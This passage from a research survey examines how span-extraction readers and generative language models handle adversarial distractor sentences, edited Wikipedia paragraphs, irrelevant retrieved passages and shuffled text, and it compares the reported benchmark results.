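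With the hard constraint, the model answered 60% of the adversarial questions and scored 71.4 F1 on them, 8.6 points more than the unconstrained model. If every abstention counted as zero, the score would be about 43, so the constraint makes sense when a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. The worst-match rule did better at the same rate of abstention. BERT's probabilities were a poor guide to when to abstain, because its most confident answers were often wrong. Chen and Durrett suggest that BERT is most confident when a distractor closely repeats the question.

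### When the evidence is in two sentences

Selection protects a reader by removing text, but it can't always distinguish a distractor from a fact that belongs to the evidence. This difficulty arises in the split version of the bridge example, where the question is "Who designed the bridge that opened in 1931?"

| Sentences passed to the reader | What they support |
|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | No designer |
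| "Ana Ruiz designed it." | Ana Ruiz designed something |
| "Paul Stern designed the rail bridge, which opened in 1958." | Paul Stern designed a different bridge |
| The first and second | Ana Ruiz |
| The second and third | Either name |

The evidence is split between two sentences, and neither is enough on its own. A selector that scores each sentence separately will probably discard both and keep the one about Paul Stern, just as a reader that relies on words shared with the question would.

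This also happens in unaltered paragraphs. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, the question is which theory states that slow geological processes are still occurring today. In the key sentence, a book promoted "the doctrine of uniformitarianism", and the next sentence begins "This theory states" and describes the processes. The selector kept that next sentence and another about catastrophism, but discarded the only sentence that named the right theory. Relabelling key sentences that the reader could not use alone may make such mistakes more likely, because it trains the selector to reject sentences that depend on their neighbours.

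Passing more sentences to the reader is the obvious remedy, but it can let the distractor back in. When the selector ranks the key sentence first, a sentence written to resemble the question is likely to come second. For an ordinary SQuAD question about when Tesla became friends with Viereck, the reader correctly answered "late 1920s" when given only the top sentence, but with the top two it answered "middle age", which is when Tesla befriended Mark Twain. Min and colleagues tested distractors only with a single selected sentence, so it is unclear how much protection would remain with two.

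MAARS has a milder form of the same problem. It keeps all the text but favours the sentence that contains the question's names, and in the Seven Years' War example the name and the duration were in different sentences.

Sub-part alignment could in principle avoid this problem. If the coreference system links "it" to "The bridge", a path runs from "Ana Ruiz" through "designed" and the bridge to "opened" and "1931", and neighbouring parts of the question stay within three links of each other. The distractor has no counterpart for 1931. But the method depends on that coreference link. Among the errors under the hard constraint, Chen and Durrett found cases where no path connected the matching name to the answer, because the two sentences were related by something other than coreference. They did not test split sentences.

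Filters for generative models involve the same tradeoff. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) tests a filter that keeps a passage only if it supports the proposed answer. In its experiments, the filter prevented harm from irrelevant text but also discarded relevant passages.

Newer selectors judge a sentence together with the text around it. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) compares several systems for copying evidence word for word from research papers. One is Provence, a 2025 model that removes irrelevant sentences. It is designed like a reranker and processes the question and passage together, so its score for "Ana Ruiz designed it" could depend on the sentence before, which was impossible for the 2018 selector. The benchmark pairs 100 questions with retrieved passages, 53 of which contain no evidence, so it tests whether a system can return nothing. It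 does not test whether a system can handle planted distractors or split sentences.

The opposite approach is to remove one suspicious sentence and keep everything else, which leaves scattered evidence in place. *EXCISE* (2026) does this for multiple-choice medical questions, not span extraction. Of the sentences that seem out of place in a patient's case, it blocks the one whose removal most weakens the model's current decision. In a harder test, each case contained a planted distractor and a harmless irrelevant sentence. When the distractor had turned a right answer wrong, *EXCISE* blocked it 54% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. A version that only looked for the most out-of-place sentence blocked the distractor 24% to 31% of the time and usually blocked the harmless sentence instead.

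Identifying distractors by influence alone would be risky, because when the answer is right, the sentence that most supports it is the key sentence. The check for whether a sentence fits the case has to keep the method from treating that key sentence as a distractor. This check may be harder to apply to a SQuAD paragraph, where a sentence about another bridge or Bowl also fits the topic.

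## Generative language models given the same kinds of context

A span reader can only copy its answer from the context. A generative language model writes its answer one token at a time and can choose any token in its vocabulary. Each choice depends on the context $p$, the question $q$ and the tokens already written, so an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens has the probability

$$P(y\mid p,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid p,q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

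Generative language models don't produce start and end scores, so a researcher can't check whether the highest-scoring span lies in the distractor, only whether the answer's words occur there.

The model may also answer from memory. Language models train on huge amounts of text, often including Wikipedia, so a model might name John Elway without using the Super Bowl paragraph. If it still answers correctly after someone adds a distractor, it may have rejected the distractor, or it may have answered without using the paragraph. Asking the question without any context helps to distinguish these cases, because only questions that the model can't answer from memory test its reading.

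Generated answers are also harder to score. If a model writes "John Elway was the quarterback who was 38 at the time", exact match is 0 and F1 is only 0.36, although the answer is correct. Inclusion match is more lenient and counts any response that contains a reference answer as correct. That includes this response, but also the incorrect "Jeff Dean broke John Elway's record". And like F1, inclusion match is 0 for "become a priest" when the reference is "enter the priesthood".

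### Passages with real edits

The 2025 study *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* replaced test paragraphs with versions from Wikipedia's revision history. It compared each revision of an article with the previous one to find edits to the test paragraphs. It kept edited paragraphs that still contained all the reference answers to at least one question. The questions and answers stayed the same.

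Researchers tested 42 models: 16 encoders, four sizes of Flan-T5 (an older kind of model that writes its answers) and 22 chat models. They scored the chat models by inclusion match and the others by F1.

On the full edited versions of SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0, the encoders' overall F1 fell by only 0.2% to 1.5%. Edits did more harm when they changed the sentence containing the answer. Among the sampled answerable questions, that sentence was unchanged in 71.5% of cases where every encoder still answered correctly, but in only 34.5% of cases where an edit made at least one encoder fail.

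The researchers then collected edited paragraphs that had defeated encoders and tested all three kinds of model on them.

| Model (2025, paragraphs chosen from SQuAD 1.1) | Score | Original | Edited | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | F1 | 90.2 | 79.5 | −11.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | F1 | 92.5 | 78.5 | −15.2% |
| Flan-T5-xl | F1 | 91.6 | 81.5 | −11.1% |
| GPT-4o | Inclusion match | 93.2 | 85.9 | −7.8% |
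| Qwen2.5-14B | Inclusion match | 92.3 | 81.6 | −11.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Inclusion match | 87.6 | 73.9 | −15.6% |

The 22 chat models lost an average of 10.7% on these paragraphs and 9.4% on a similar set from SQuAD 2.0. These losses can't be fairly compared with the encoders' loss of about 1%, because the researchers picked the paragraphs for having made encoders fail. The results show that many of the encoders' errors carry over to generative models, but not how often an ordinary edit misleads a generative model.

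Some of the edits also damaged the evidence. Annotators checked 210 edited paragraphs that had misled an encoder and judged that a person could still find the right answer in 86% of them. If the chosen paragraphs include a similar share of invalid edits, a careful person's score could fall by up to 14%. On the SQuAD 1.1 set, the scores of 19 of the 22 chat models fell by less than that.

The study also applied the method to seven other datasets, without selecting for encoder failures, and tested 13 chat models on them. The average loss was 3.9% on yes-or-no questions and 4.7% on HotpotQA, but 22.2% on DROP, whose questions often involve counting or arithmetic. Invalid edits may explain part of the DROP result. An edit can change a number needed for the calculation, but the researchers' filter would keep the paragraph if the old answer still appeared in it.

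Researchers added 5,262 edited paragraphs to SQuAD 1.1's training data and retrained six encoders to see whether training on real edits helps. DeBERTa-large's F1 on the edited test paragraphs rose from 78.5 to 81.5, and three others also improved, but BERT-large and RoBERTa-large each lost about 3 points. Training on artificial changes to words and letters sometimes helped more than training on real edits. They retrained no generative models, so the experiments don't show whether such training would help those.

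### Distracting passages in retrieved text

In an early study of distractors and generative models, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell sharply. Much of the later work concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Some of these passages match the topic but don't contain the answer.

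Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading such a passage is. They gave a model the question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $p$, and told it to abstain if the passage didn't contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it doesn't abstain:

$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{no response}\mid q,p)$$

If the model gives abstaining a probability of 0.3, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.7. One irrelevant passage was then put next to the passage with the correct answer. The irrelevant passage was called weak if its distracting effect was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8.

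| Model (Natural Questions, 2025) | Accuracy with the correct passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

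Hard distractors lowered scores much more than weak ones, and even the 70-billion-parameter model lost about 6 points. One question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the distractor mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* only as a film that people wrongly link to the song. Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". This distractor resembles the negated ones that misled span readers, although those readers mostly abstained instead of giving the false answer.

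The measure doesn't completely separate distraction from memory, because a model that knows the answer may respond regardless of what the passage contains. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter when the score only ranks passages for the same question. But their cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 apply across questions, so some passages may count as hard only because the model already knew the answer. This would probably make hard distractors look less harmful than they are.

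A better search system can return irrelevant passages that are more distracting. The irrelevant passages ranked highest were the most distracting, and adding a reranker made the top ones even more so. Similarly, AddSent's sentences distract models because they resemble the question. Passages that distracted one model also tended to distract the others.

Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages chosen for their distracting effect. In half of the examples, one of the five contained the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 73.5 to 82.0. Almost all of the gain came from questions for which no passage contained the answer, where accuracy rose from 39.8 to 68.9. Accuracy hardly changed when a relevant passage was present (86.4 to 87.0). The model had mainly become better at ignoring useless passages and answering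 from memory. That is valuable for a search assistant, but a span reader cannot answer from memory, and under SQuAD 2.0 rules it should abstain when the passages don't contain the answer.

Other tests have found similar or larger losses. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) added four misleading paragraphs to questions that combine several facts, and GPT-4 lost 14 points of F1. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a language model's accuracy on medical questions fell from 35.1% to 22.8% with conflicting passages and to 24.6% with adversarial ones. These percentages could have come from a test of 57 questions, with 20, 13 and 14 correct answers, though a larger test could also produce them. If the test had 57 questions, the losses are only six or seven answers, which is weak evidence.

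### Reasoning models and long distractors

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them notice that a passage is irrelevant. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven such models on 11 datasets, adding random documents, unrelated chat histories or distractors that resemble the question. Most of the distractors were over 12,000 tokens long, roughly a hundred times the length of a SQuAD paragraph.

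Only a few of the datasets involve answering questions from documents. One of them, MuSiQue, has questions that combine several facts.

| MuSiQue score (2026) | No distractor | Random documents | Distractors like the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
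| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |

Random documents made little difference to Gemini-2.5-Pro's score, but distractors that resembled the question lowered it by 50 points, so the extra length can't explain most of the loss. DeepSeek-R1 lost 11 points with random documents and only 2 more with distractors that resembled the question, so the amount of text may have caused most of its loss. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

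The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 80%", is for the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and uses a harmonic mean over all 11 datasets, which include tests of tool use and social bias. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest score, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls less, from 48.5 to 26.8, or by 45%.

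When a distractor was more similar to the question, the models wrote longer reasoning but were less accurate. The team also tested simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added, similar to those Shi, Chen and colleagues used in 2023. On these, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave more attention to the distractor's tokens when it answered wrongly. This correlation doesn't show that the attention caused the errors, since a model may also attend to a sentence in order to reject it.

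Lee and colleagues tried several remedies. The weakest model scored 60.0 on MuSiQue without distractors and 8.1 with distractors that resembled the question. A special prompt raised the second score to 13.1, fine-tuning on examples with distractors lowered it to 7.1, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised it to 34.3. Adding a reward for quoting the helpful part of the context, which the paper recommends, gave only 30.3 on MuSiQue but raised the average over all 11 datasets, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

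### Where the information is

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reported that language models used information at the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than information in the middle. This differs from the position bias of extractive models, which came from where answers appeared in their fine-tuning data.

The newer distractor studies provide little evidence on whether the position effect has shrunk. Amiraz and colleagues tested each pair of passages in both orders to account for it, but reported only the average. Lee and colleagues moved the distractor relative to the question, and found the largest drop in performance when an unrelated chat history came after the question. The models tended to reply to the last message, which is sensible in a conversation but has little to do with reading a passage.

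They advise putting the question last, after the retrieved text. This advice follows from their chat-history result but seems to conflict with their document result, in which scores were lower when long documents came before the question. They suggest that the models lose track of the question in that case. Neither result shows what happens when only the key sentence moves within the input, which a direct test would measure.

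### Shuffled reasoning and shuffled evidence

Two papers from 2026 shuffled text and reached nearly opposite conclusions about order. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning chains, the steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer. They collected chains from three models, shuffled the lines, and gave each model the question with its own shuffled chain. They also started the answer with words such as "Thus, the answer is" so that the model couldn't solve the problem again from scratch.

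| Accuracy, original → shuffled lines (2026) | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 → 78.0 | 55.9 → 46.3 | 58.1 → 55.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 → 90.9 | 50.3 → 43.4 | 71.2 → 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 → 89.7 | 63.5 → 61.0 | 78.8 → 78.8 |

The abstract reports a loss of less than half a point. This is true for mathematics and for two of the three models on science, but programming scores fell by 2 to 10 points. Order may matter more in programming because the model has to write a whole program instead of a number or a letter.

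A reasoning chain is a much easier text than a shuffled SQuAD paragraph, partly because it usually states its conclusion, often several times. The chain in the paper's example includes "Thus answer 70" more than once, and shuffling whole lines leaves those statements intact. When Chen and colleagues masked the answer wherever it occurred in the mathematics chains, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Shuffling the lines as well lowered it only to 71.3%, so the model wasn't just copying a stated answer. However, a line of a calculation often contains enough information to show where it belongs, unlike a sentence that begins "They hold".

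They also inserted a false answer, "Thus answer: 123.", up to three times as often as the true one. GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed at 91.3% in ordinary chains and fell from 90.9% to 86.3% in shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the model doesn't output whichever answer occurs most often. But it is a mild test of distractors, because the false answer was the same for every problem and had no calculation supporting it, whereas AddSent tailors each sentence to its question.

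Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETRACER*, found that sentence order strongly affected a model that labels each sentence in the source documents as supporting a given sentence of a generated response, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. When they shuffled the source sentences, F1 for contradictions fell from 89.20 to 70.35, a relative loss of 21.1%, while F1 for support fell only from 75.58 to 70.42. (F1 here measures correct labels, not shared words.) For contradictions, shuffling removed almost all the benefit of processing the sentences together, since a version that judged each pair of sentences separately, and so couldn't be affected by order, scored 70.04.

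Chu and colleagues conclude that detecting contradictions depends on how sentences relate to one another in the text. The effect of shuffling may also come from how the dataset was built. Only 94 of the 3,340 contradictions occurred naturally. Annotators wrote the rest, in paragraphs that the team added to the context as separate documents. A model trained on this data could learn that contradicting sentences come in groups, and shuffling would scatter the groups. The training data also varied the order of the documents but not of the sentences, so the model had not been trained on shuffled sentences.

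Neither paper tests whether a generative model can answer a question from a passage with its sentences out of order. Chen and colleagues' models take their own reasoning as input, and the *ETRACER* model is an encoder with 395 million parameters that does not answer questions. The closest evidence on shuffled passages is still the 2019 and 2020 work on BERT.

### Alterations without a direct test here

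The evidence is most direct for removed sentences, because Lei and Liu's deletion tests used generative models, although only fairly small ones. There is plenty of related evidence on added distractors, but most of it involves whole passages or much longer texts. The AddSent scores that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh reported in 2026 are for ELECTRA, a span reader, and none of the studies described here gives an AddSent score for a generative model from 2025 or 2026.

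These papers also don't measure how a generative model's answers change when someone splits the key sentence, merges it with another or moves it within a short passage. The Wikipedia edits may include some changes of this kind, but the results for generative models aren't broken down by type of edit. The paired bridge sentences would work for these models too. The bridge and its designers are invented, so a model can't know the answer from memory, and the same should be true of any passage in such a test.
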